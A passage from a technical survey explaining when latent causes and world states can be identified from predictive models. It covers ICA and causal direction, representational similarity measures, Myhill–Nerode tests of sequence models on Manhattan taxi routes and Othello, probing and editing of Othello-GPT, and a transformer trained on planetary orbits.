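- Each breakdown is minor or major from the start, with equal probability. Engineers fix a minor one with probability 0.6 each day and a major one with probability 0.2.
- Every breakdown starts out minor. Each day, engineers fix it with probability 0.4, it becomes major with probability 0.2, and otherwise it stays minor. They fix a major one with probability 0.2 each day.

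Under both mechanisms, the probability that the machine is still down is 60% after one day, 40% after two and 28.8% after three, and the probabilities match on every later day. If working days also follow the same rule under both, the logs have identical distributions. A predictor could therefore reach the lowest possible loss on the log without determining whether breakdowns get worse. The owner would still want to know, because acting early to stop a minor fault from growing helps only under the second mechanism.

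Causal direction can be unidentifiable even when every variable is visible. Let X and Y be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. In one mechanism, X causes Y:

Y = 0.8X + noise.

In the other, Y causes X:

X = 0.8Y + noise.

In each case the noise is Gaussian and independent of the cause. Its variance is 0.36, so the effect has variance 0.8² + 0.36 = 1. Both mechanisms give X and Y the same means and a correlation of 0.8. With the variances fixed, these determine a joint Gaussian distribution, so the two joint distributions are the same. Given an observation of X = 1, the expected value of Y is 0.8 under either mechanism.

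The mechanisms give different results when someone forces X to 1. If X causes Y, the mean of Y becomes 0.8. If Y causes X, forcing X overrides the equation for X but doesn't affect Y, so the mean of Y stays at 0. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates questions about observations, questions about interventions, and questions about what would have happened in a particular case. Log loss on passively collected data measures a model's performance only on questions about observations.

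### Non-Gaussian variables and linear decoders

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent latent variables from their mixtures. With a linear decoder, it works if at most one of the variables is Gaussian. To see why, take two independent variables spread evenly over a square centered at 0 and rotate them by 45°, which turns the square into a diamond. When one of the new variables is at its highest value, the other has to be 0, so the two are no longer independent and the rotation can be detected.

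For smooth densities, the proof that Hyvärinen and colleagues present comes down to one equation in the case of two variables. Let hᵢ be the second derivative of the log density of zᵢ. If the rotated variables are also independent, then at every point

sin θ · cos θ · (h₁(z₁) − h₂(z₂)) = 0.

For a Gaussian with variance 1, h is −1 everywhere. If both variables are Gaussian, the bracket is therefore always 0 and any angle works. If at least one variable is not Gaussian, its h varies from point to point, so the bracket cannot always be 0. The angle must then be a multiple of 90°, which only swaps the variables or changes their signs. The order, sign and scale of the variables remain undetermined, but this is harmless.

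Non-Gaussian noise can reveal causal direction too. Suppose X causes Y as before, but X and the noise are both spread evenly over an interval. The spread of Y is then the same at every value of X, but the spread of X shrinks to zero at the extremes of Y, because Y can reach its maximum only if X and the noise both do. An equation of the form X = 0.8Y + independent noise can't produce that pattern.

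### Time and context

Darmois's construction makes the new variables independent of each other at a single moment. If the latent variables in a time series are independent, the value of z₁ today must also be independent of the value of z₂ yesterday and on every earlier day. A false set of variables will usually break some of these conditions. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe proofs that the variables are identifiable, even with a general nonlinear decoder, if each variable depends strongly enough on its own past.

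Changes in the latent variables' distributions can also help, even when the variables are Gaussian. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variance 1 in one period, but the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in another. Rotating them by 45° gives new variables that are uncorrelated in the first period but have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. Only the original variables, up to order, sign and scale, are independent in both periods.

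With a nonlinear decoder, the argument depends on the decoder staying the same. The log density of an observation x is the sum of the log densities of its latent variables plus a term for how much the decoder stretches or squeezes space at that point. Subtracting the log density in period 0 from the one in period t removes the decoder's term:

ln pₜ(x) − ln p₀(x) = Σᵢ [ ln pₜ,ᵢ(zᵢ) − ln p₀,ᵢ(zᵢ) ].

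The left side depends only on the observed distributions, and each term on the right involves a single latent variable. In the simplest version of the theorem, each term is a fixed function of zᵢ multiplied by a number that changes from period to period. If there are more periods than variables, and the periods differ enough, these equations determine the functions up to a linear mixture, which ordinary ICA can undo. The method may still recover only a function of each variable, such as its square.

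Any observed auxiliary variable can replace time periods if it changes the distributions of the latent variables but not the decoder. In the household electricity meter example, this could be the school calendar, which affects how many children are at home. The calendar would not qualify if each child also used more electricity during the holidays, because the decoder would then change too.

These theorems also assume that the observations at each moment are enough to determine the latent variables. A single meter reading cannot determine both the number of adults and the number of children, so a model would need several measurements at once. The machine log has plenty of time structure but fails this assumption, because a 0 can mean either a minor or a major fault.

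### Interventions

An intervention can settle the two-variable example by setting X and checking whether Y responds. When the variables are hidden, researchers use several data sets, each collected after a change to the mechanism of one hidden variable. With the correct variables, each change can be explained by altering only one mechanism, whereas variables that mix the true ones together would generally require altering several at once.

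Recovering the hidden variables may not be enough to predict what actions do. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which the latent variables are identifiable, but a causal model over them doesn't correctly describe the available actions as interventions. Guaranteeing that it does requires further assumptions.

### Restricting the decoder

Researchers can also rule out some decoders. A linear decoder is the simplest restriction, and others limit how many observed variables each latent variable can affect. In June 2026, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved a more general result for decoders in which each latent variable changes the observation in its own direction, at right angles to the others:

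∂f/∂zᵢ · ∂f/∂zⱼ = 0 for any two different latent variables zᵢ and zⱼ.

For images, this means that the small pixel changes caused by altering an object's size must be perpendicular to those caused by altering its colour, when each set of changes is written as a list of numbers. A further technical condition requires any interaction between the variables to be visible already when they change one at a time. If the latent variables are also independent, and at most one is Gaussian, they can be recovered up to their order and a rescaling of each.

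The result extends to dependent variables if every combination of their values can occur. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. The position can be described by distances along two sides, or by distance and angle from a fixed point. Both descriptions have perpendicular directions, but only the first allows every combination, because the corners of the field are further from the fixed point than the sides are. On a field shaped like a section of a ring, distance and angle would allow every combination instead. Requiring every combination was not enough in Wang and Jordan's theorem, because stirring the disc preserved them all. The requirement of perpendicular directions rules out that example, since stirring shears the disc.

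Simon and colleagues tested the theory on data that met its conditions, with three, six or nine latent variables. They trained 720 normalizing flows, which are networks that learn an invertible map between latent variables and data. All fitted the data about equally well, as measured by KL divergence. The ordinary flows consistently failed to recover the latent variables, while those trained with a penalty for non-perpendicular directions did much better and often recovered them almost perfectly. A model's loss therefore did not show whether it had found the latent variables.

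They also offer an explanation for why VAEs partly succeed. A standard VAE adds independent noise to each latent variable, which indirectly favours perpendicular directions. When they replaced this noise with a more flexible kind, one common disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a data set of simple three-dimensional shapes.

Simon and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem. Locatello and colleagues proved theirs for arbitrary decoders to show that some restriction is necessary. Simon and colleagues supply one and argue that it captures what people mean by separate concepts. This is a proposal about which variables to count as separate, and a physical process could still have causes whose effects are not perpendicular.

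### How far can anyone check these conditions?

Each condition has a part that the data can test and a part that someone has to justify in another way.

| Condition | What the data can show | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder, non-Gaussian variables | Whether the recovered variables are non-Gaussian and independent | That the decoder really is linear, since a nonlinear one with other variables could give the same data; for causal direction, that there is no hidden common cause |
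| Time structure or an auxiliary variable | Whether the observations depend on their past, or change with the auxiliary variable | That the decoder stays the same, and that the latent variables are independent of each other |
| Interventions | Whether the observations change | That each intervention altered the mechanism of only the intended variable |
| Perpendicular directions | Whether a model of this kind can fit the data | That the true decoder has this property, and that all combinations of values can occur |

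Passing the test in the last row is weak evidence. A decoder that copies the latent variables into the observations has perpendicular directions and can fit any data if the latent variables are allowed to depend on each other in any way.

Experiments in which researchers control the true causes are more informative. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five causes were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. To test a method that learns from interventions, the researchers gave it 60,000 images and chose the settings so that the causes met its assumptions.

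The method scored 0.285 on the real images and 0.891 on images from a simulator without noise, where 1 is perfect recovery. The real images contained enough information to recover the causes, since an ordinary network trained with the correct answers could do so. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise from the light and the camera, which the method's theory does not account for. Most of the methods they tested failed even on the simulated data. They note that failure in such a simple system is informative, but success would not guarantee that a method works elsewhere.

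According to *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), all identifiability metrics, which score recovery of the hidden variables, fail in at least one common evaluation setting each.

### When do equal predictions mean equivalent representations?

Most predictors, including language models, have no explicit latent variables to recover. But if two models make identical predictions, their internal vectors just before the output are the same up to an invertible linear map.

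A model of this kind turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, and has another vector g(y) for each possible output y, such as each token in a vocabulary. The softmax function then gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Comparing y with a fixed reference output y₀ gives

ln( p(y|x) / p(y₀|x) ) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Each output contributes one linear equation for f(x), and M independent equations determine it. The diversity condition guarantees that there are enough, by requiring M of the differences g(y) − g(y₀) to be linearly independent, and likewise for differences between the vectors f(x). Let the columns of the matrix L be M such differences in one model, and those of L′ the corresponding differences in another. If the models give identical probabilities, the left sides match, so Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) and

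f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ f′(x).

The condition is easy for a language model to meet. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each vector.

Four labels and two-dimensional vectors are enough to show how Nielsen and colleagues constructed their counterexamples for models whose predictions are only nearly equal. In the first model, the output vectors for cat, dog, car and ship point north, east, south and west. In the second, dog and car are swapped. All the output vectors have length ρ, and each model represents a picture by a unit vector in the same direction as the output vector for the correct label.

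Both models favour the correct label equally strongly and differ only in how they rank the wrong ones. Given a picture of a cat, the first model ranks dog above car, and the second does the reverse. As ρ grows, both give almost all their probability to cat, so the KL divergence between them shrinks, from about 0.13 nats when ρ is 3 to about 0.0005 when ρ is 10. The pictures' vectors don't change with ρ, and no linear map turns one model's arrangement into the other's. Such a map would have to keep north in place, and therefore south too, but the vectors for pictures of cars point south in the first model and east in the second.

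In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a measure of linear similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, stayed at about 0.001 or below.

A similar rearrangement occurred in ordinary image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors. Two training runs reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The linear similarity was 0.55. The classifiers' predictions also differed, with a KL divergence of more than 1, so this is an example of different representations with nearly equal losses, but not with nearly equal predictions.

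KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it weights each difference in log probability by the probability itself. Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose the log-likelihood variance distance, which gives improbable outputs as much weight as probable ones. Its main term, for an output y, is

√Var[ ln p(y|x)/ψ(y) − ln p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ],

where the variance is over inputs x, and p and p′ are the two models' probabilities. The scaling factor ψ(y) is the standard deviation, over inputs, of ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x) in the first model, and ψ′(y) is the same for the second. The distance is the largest such term over the outputs, or the largest of some similar terms that compare inputs and scales. If it is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, on a scale where 0 means equivalent, is at most 2Mε.

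In the simulation, this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero. But the guarantee is hard to use in practice. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, it is informative only if the distance is below 0.0005, and the image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. In another experiment with small networks on artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this distance and to have more similar representations, so large models may do better than the worst case.

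*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* proposes a simpler alternative, which compares the scores that two models give to each output before the softmax turns them into probabilities. A small KL divergence does limit this logit distance if every output has at least some minimum probability τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) · KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

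The choice of distance matters when developers train a student network to imitate a teacher, which they usually do by minimising KL divergence. In one experiment, the teacher classified bird images and also represented attributes such as crest colour. Students trained with KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but a linear probe on their internal vectors identified the attributes only slightly better than chance. Students trained to match the teacher's scores classified the birds a little less well but kept much more information about the attributes.

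## How can one test whether a sequence model tracks the true state of its world?

In a board game or on a street map, experimenters know the true state that a model would have to track at every moment. The obvious test is to show the model the start of a game or route and check whether its most probable next move is legal, but a model can score nearly 100% without tracking the state at all.

### Why legal moves are weak evidence

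Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the problem with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A disc can go in any column that isn't full, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

Suppose a model always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, the share of states with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. Every move is legal in those states, so the model nearly always predicts a legal move even though it has no information about the board.

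Vafa and colleagues describe the rules as a deterministic finite automaton, here a semiautomaton in which some moves are invalid in some states. A model recovers the automaton if, after every valid history, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow. They prove that a model does this if it correctly identifies the full set of legal next moves after every such history. Getting these sets almost right is not enough, as the Connect-4 example shows. The usual test also checks only the model's top choice, so it can't detect when the model wrongly rules out a legal move.

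### Same state, same continuations

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives a better test. Two histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations. An experimenter can therefore test for states without looking inside the model, but may need long continuations. For one pair of Connect-4 positions, the shortest continuation that is legal from only one of them has four moves. About 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves are legal from both.

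A tiny version of the game has two columns, A and B, that hold two discs each. After either the history A (one disc in column A) or the history B (one disc in column B), both columns are legal next moves. But the continuation BB is legal only after A, because after B it would put a third disc in column B.

Vafa and colleagues call the set of such continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary. It contains every continuation that is legal after one history but not the other, cut off at the move that makes the difference. For A against B, the boundary is BB, ABB and BAB. The histories AB and BA lead to the same board, so their boundary is empty.

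They turn this into two tests:

- **Sequence compression** uses two histories that lead to the same state. The model scores 0 if it allows some continuation after one history but not after the other, and 1 otherwise. The average over many states is the compression precision.
- **Sequence distinction** uses two histories that lead to different states. Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after the first history but not after the second. Distinction precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really does separate the two states.

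Two invented models of the tiny game show why both tests are necessary. The memoryless model always gives each column a probability of one half. The order-sensitive model allows exactly the legal moves, except that it never plays A after the history BA.

| | Memoryless model | Order-sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Are its moves always legal? | No | Yes |
| Compression precision, AB against BA | 1 | 0 |
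| Distinction recall, A against B | 0 | 1 |

The memoryless model treats all histories alike, so it misses every real difference between them but adds no false ones. The order-sensitive model captures all three real differences between A and B and would get a perfect score for legal moves, but it treats AB and BA differently even though the boards are identical.

Trained models give every move at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed only if its probability is above 1%. They also can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30 from the model. This can miss errors, so the reported scores are upper bounds. Both tests compare the model with a complete automaton, so they work only where someone already knows the rules.

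### A street map of Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and generated routes between them on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and then a compass direction for every step. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

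The models were good at finding routes. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of origins and destinations were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path model were the true shortest path. A linear probe could usually read the current intersection from the network's last layer. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
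|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly. But in half of the compression tests, it allowed different continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. It scored 100% when only the next turn was compared, so its errors appeared only in longer continuations.

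The shortest-path models have low recall partly because their training data leave out legal turns that lead away from the destination, so even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give those turns almost no probability. The random-walk model's training routes included turns of every kind, so this omission can't explain any shortfall in its recall. That model also had far more training data than the shortest-path model and about 17 times as many weights, so its better scores may not come from the random routes alone.

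Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from each model's routes to show what the errors look like. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections and adds a real street wherever a route follows one. When a route makes an impossible turn, the algorithm adds the false street that lets the route continue for as long as possible. The map from the random-walk model contained streets whose direction didn't match their label and streets that would have to pass over others.

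A model with a correct map might still make occasional errors, so the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one, and the model's errors therefore weren't just random. But the algorithm always produces a map, so its output is not evidence that the network contains one.

A test with detours showed that the errors can matter in practice. At each step, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

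| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-path training routes average just under 40 turns, so at a 1% detour rate about a third of similar routes would include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour usually made the model fail. The random-walk model did well even when half of its turns were replaced, so its compression errors did little harm on this task until detours were very frequent. When each detour used the model's least probable legal turn instead of a random one, its score at the 75% rate fell to 51%.

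Vafa and colleagues also tested several language models on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information, but its compression precision was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it usually judged some further statement differently depending on which set it had seen.

### Othello from the outside

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns each square.

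Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or the board. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games and another from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. The top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the championship version and 0.01% for the synthetic one. Memorisation can't explain the synthetic version's low error rate. When they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from its training data, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

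Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the same two models. The synthetic model scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The championship model scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. With random detours in 10% of moves, 97% of the synthetic model's games remained valid, compared with 5% of the championship model's.

As with taxi routes, the model trained on random games recovered more of the rules. Experts avoid many legal moves, so championship games contain little evidence that those moves are legal. But the model trained on random games also had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from, and the compression test used histories from random games, which resembled only that model's training data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of random play from the effects of having more data and a test closer to the training data.

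The synthetic model's scores are strong evidence that it has recovered the true mechanism's outputs, well beyond the next move. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, they also indicate that its behaviour groups histories into the right states. But we can't tell from the scores what steps the model uses to compute its outputs, because a network that combined the moves in a tree, as in the proofs about shallow transformers, could also get perfect scores.

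### Othello from the inside

Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside Othello-GPT by training probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, only somewhat fewer than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did much better on the model trained on synthetic games. Their error rate at the seventh layer was 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

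The linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that the network encodes each square linearly as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the perspective of the player about to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports that linear probes with these labels reached 99.5% accuracy in the later layers. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two in the way required, just as it can't compute parity.

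These results support the view that the network recovers the same states, since its activations contain the whole board. They may also support recovery of the same variables, depending on whether one describes the board by colour or by owner. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the evidence to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and found that they learned very similar board features.

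A probe can miss inconsistent behaviour. In the taxi experiment, the probe found the current intersection 99% of the time, even though the model failed half of the compression tests. A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues edited the board representation as well as probing it. They changed the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers could still draw on unedited information. The predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

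Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, used a simpler edit, shifting the activations along directions found by linear probes, and achieved near-perfect control over which moves the model treated as legal. This is evidence that the network uses its board representation to choose moves, although a successful edit doesn't by itself show how the network normally computes them.

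The network has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't work out the board by flipping the discs one move at a time, as a player does. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), an interim report from a research training programme, presents evidence that the network combines many local rules instead.

For example, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only in this part of the board. It is sometimes wrong about B4 and C4, but later layers correct the mistake.

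The network's choice of legal moves also seems to depend on local rules. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal, and jylin04 and collaborators found 610 neurons that detect groups of them almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers reduced the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and raised the probability of moves to other squares by an average of 0.03%. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which helps because corner squares, for instance, are rarely legal early on.

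This is evidence that the model did not recover the same steps the game uses, even though its outputs and states match the game closely. The report doesn't rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

### Does a different training objective help?

A transformer can look back at any earlier token when it needs to, so next-token prediction gives it little reason to summarise the past in a compact state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add such a reason during training. Let hₜ be the transformer's final internal vector after t tokens. A small second network receives only hₜ and the next token, and has to predict hₜ₊₁. The training loss becomes

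next-token loss + λ₁ · (error in predicting hₜ₊₁) + λ₂ · KL,

where the KL term compares the token probabilities that follow from the true and the predicted vector, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each addition. The small network isn't needed once training is over.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ contains everything in the past that matters for the future. It gives the right probabilities for the next token. Together with that token, it gives hₜ₊₁, which gives the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. They call such a vector a belief state, but a vector that stored the entire history would also satisfy both conditions. So any pressure to merge histories that lead to the same state must come from the limited size of the vector and the small network.

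They tested the method on Vafa and colleagues' random walks and compared it with multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. The last column gives the share of routes that were valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns.

| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 95% |
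| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 0.71 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction had the best compression score, and the false streets on its reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local. It still failed 29% of the compression tests, and it did no better on detours than ordinary multi-token prediction. Teoh and colleagues do not report distinction scores for these models.

The choice of objective also made less difference than the rest of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues' random-walk model scored 0.50 for compression and 74% with the same rate of detours. Teoh and colleagues' next-token model did much better with the same objective, using 48 narrow layers and six passes through the data instead of one. Part of this gain may come from an easier test, since they used only destinations within 50 steps.

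Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 moves to track even rearrangements of five objects, one of the non-solvable semiautomata. The transformer failed on longer sequences, but the small helper network was over 95% accurate on sequences of 36 moves when it ran by itself from the first move, updating its state once per move. Training had therefore produced a working update rule in the helper network but not in the transformer.

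Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyse a side effect of multi-token prediction in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*. Multi-token prediction pulls together the internal vectors of histories that share a future, which helps with compression but can also blur which next steps are possible. They trained a simple linear model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data, because D leads to E just as C does. They call such illegal shortcuts structural hallucinations.

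The proposed remedy adds two terms to the multi-token loss, each with a weight of 0.1. One pulls the vector that the model predicts for a later step towards the vector it has when it reaches that step along the true path. The other pulls the predicted vector towards the model's stored vector for the correct token. On random graphs, the probability of an illegal shortcut was 0.000027 with ordinary next-token training and 0.000104 when the model was trained to predict four tokens ahead. The remedy reduced the higher figure to 0.000063, still more than twice the level for next-token training.

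On the taxi data, they trained their models on shortest paths:

| Training objective | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens, with remedy | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

The remedy slightly improved compression and the handling of detours, but it lowered distinction precision relative to next-token training. With four tokens instead of eight, distinction precision fell less, to 0.327, and compression reached 0.135. All of these models remain far from the true map, and a detour rate of only 1% causes more than a quarter of their routes to fail.

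### Building the mechanism into the architecture

Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, designed a transformer whose weights can be read as rules. STRIPS is a standard language for planning problems. A state is a list of facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, and it makes some facts true and others false. For example, stacking block A on block B requires that the gripper is holding A and that B is clear. Afterwards, A is on B, the gripper is empty and B is no longer clear.

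The network receives only sequences of actions, with a label for whether each action was possible, and is never given the facts. The STRIPS Transformer has one attention head for each potential fact. For every action, a head has three weights between 0 and 1, which represent whether the action requires the fact, whether it changes the fact, and whether the change makes the fact false. To check whether an action is possible, the head finds the most recent earlier action that changed the fact. If the current action requires the fact and that earlier action made it false, the current action is impossible.

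To find the most recent change, the head uses stick-breaking attention. If S(i, j) is the match between action i and an earlier action j, the weight on j is

S(i, j) × Π (1 − S(i, k)), over all k between j and i.

A perfect match at a later position k makes one factor zero, so all the weight goes to the latest match. With the right weights, the network classifies every sequence correctly, whatever its length. Rounding each trained weight to 0 or 1 gives STRIPS rules that an ordinary planning program can use.

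Although the architecture can represent the mechanism exactly, training did not reliably find the weights that do so. In the larger block-stacking task, when each sequence listed its initial facts separately, the extracted rules solved an average of 53% of planning problems over three runs. In the larger maze, they solved none.

A more conventional transformer with stick-breaking attention and no built-in rules did better. The researchers extracted rules from it by querying it after each action in the training sequences about which facts were true, then working out what each action usually required and changed. With the same format, these rules solved all the planning problems in four of the five larger domains and 98% in the maze.

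Standard transformers classified at least 99% of training sequences correctly but only 24% to 58% of much longer ones. Yet the rules extracted from their answers on short sequences solved 98% to 100% of planning problems. Those answers contained enough information to reconstruct the mechanism, even though the networks did not apply it reliably to long sequences.

Even the STRIPS Transformer doesn't follow the process's own steps. The planning program updates the whole state after every action, but the Transformer looks up the last change to each fact, like the one-layer solution for a memory unit. The method also needs more than ordinary next-token data. About half of the actions in the training sequences were impossible and labeled as such, and special tokens supplied the initial facts and marked queries about the final ones.

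## Did a transformer that predicts planetary orbits learn the law of gravity?

The taxi-route and Othello tests examine a model on the task it learned. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and three colleagues proposed instead giving a trained model new tasks and studying which assumptions guide its learning. They applied this method to a transformer that predicts planetary orbits and concluded that it had not learned Newtonian mechanics. Two other groups offered different explanations in February 2026. So far nobody has shown that the network predicts orbits by computing forces, and a predictor can get these orbits exactly right without doing so.

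Each training sequence described a different simulated solar system with one star and up to ten planets. It listed the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months, and a token at the start gave the interval. The researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these systems, or 20 billion tokens.

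The transformer's predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that leaves each planet where it was. It was still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

### Kepler's and Newton's descriptions

In Newton's description, a star of mass M gives a planet at position **r** the acceleration

**a** = −GM **r** / |**r**|³,

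whose size falls with the square of the distance. A simulation can use this to step forward in time. For a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + Δt² · **a**(t).

Kepler's description, which came decades earlier, is geometric. The planet moves on an ellipse with the star at one focus. If the ellipse has half-length a (in AU) and eccentricity e, which measures how elongated it is, the position at time t after the closest approach takes three steps to find:

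1. Compute the period T = √(a³/M), in years, with M in solar masses. Convert the time into an angle, μ = 2πt/T.
2. Solve Kepler's equation, E − e sin E = μ, for the angle E.
3. The position relative to the star is x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E.

For a planet with a = 1 and e = 0.5 around a star like the Sun, after a quarter of a year μ is π/2, E is about 2.02 radians, and the planet is at (−0.94, 0.78). The calculation doesn't use force or require any of the positions in between.

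Kepler's and Newton's laws give the same orbit for a single light planet around a heavy star. Vafa (2025) acknowledged this in a thread about the research, writing that for orbits alone Newton's laws "give the same predictions". Vafa's team also ignored the planets' pull on one another and generated each training orbit by solving Kepler's equation, so a low loss on this data cannot show that the model learned Newton's laws rather than Kepler's.

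Newton's laws are more useful beyond planetary orbits because they also explain pendulums, cannonballs and rockets. Vafa therefore distinguishes a prediction, which serves one task, from a world model, which generalises to many.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa's team called their test an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it retrains the whole network. It is easiest to follow on the walker between two walls, which they also tested. The histories "right" and "right, stay" both leave the walker in cell 2. The test then has four steps:

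1. Flip a coin for each cell to give it a label of 0 or 1. Build a dataset of 100 histories, each with the label of the cell it leads to.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on that dataset.
3. Record the copy's answers on other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 datasets, starting each time from the original network.

If the network's inductive bias follows the true state, an answer it learns for one history should carry over to every other history that ends in the same cell. Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's answer for history x. Averaged over datasets and pairs of histories, the two scores are

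respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for pairs in the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for pairs in different states.

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. As with the compression and distinction tests, neither score means much without the other.

For orbits, the labels are linear functions of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that learns the same labels directly from the true state. The transformer often gave different values to two orbits that the oracle gave similar values, and it gave similar values to orbits in very different states.

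### What the network did with forces

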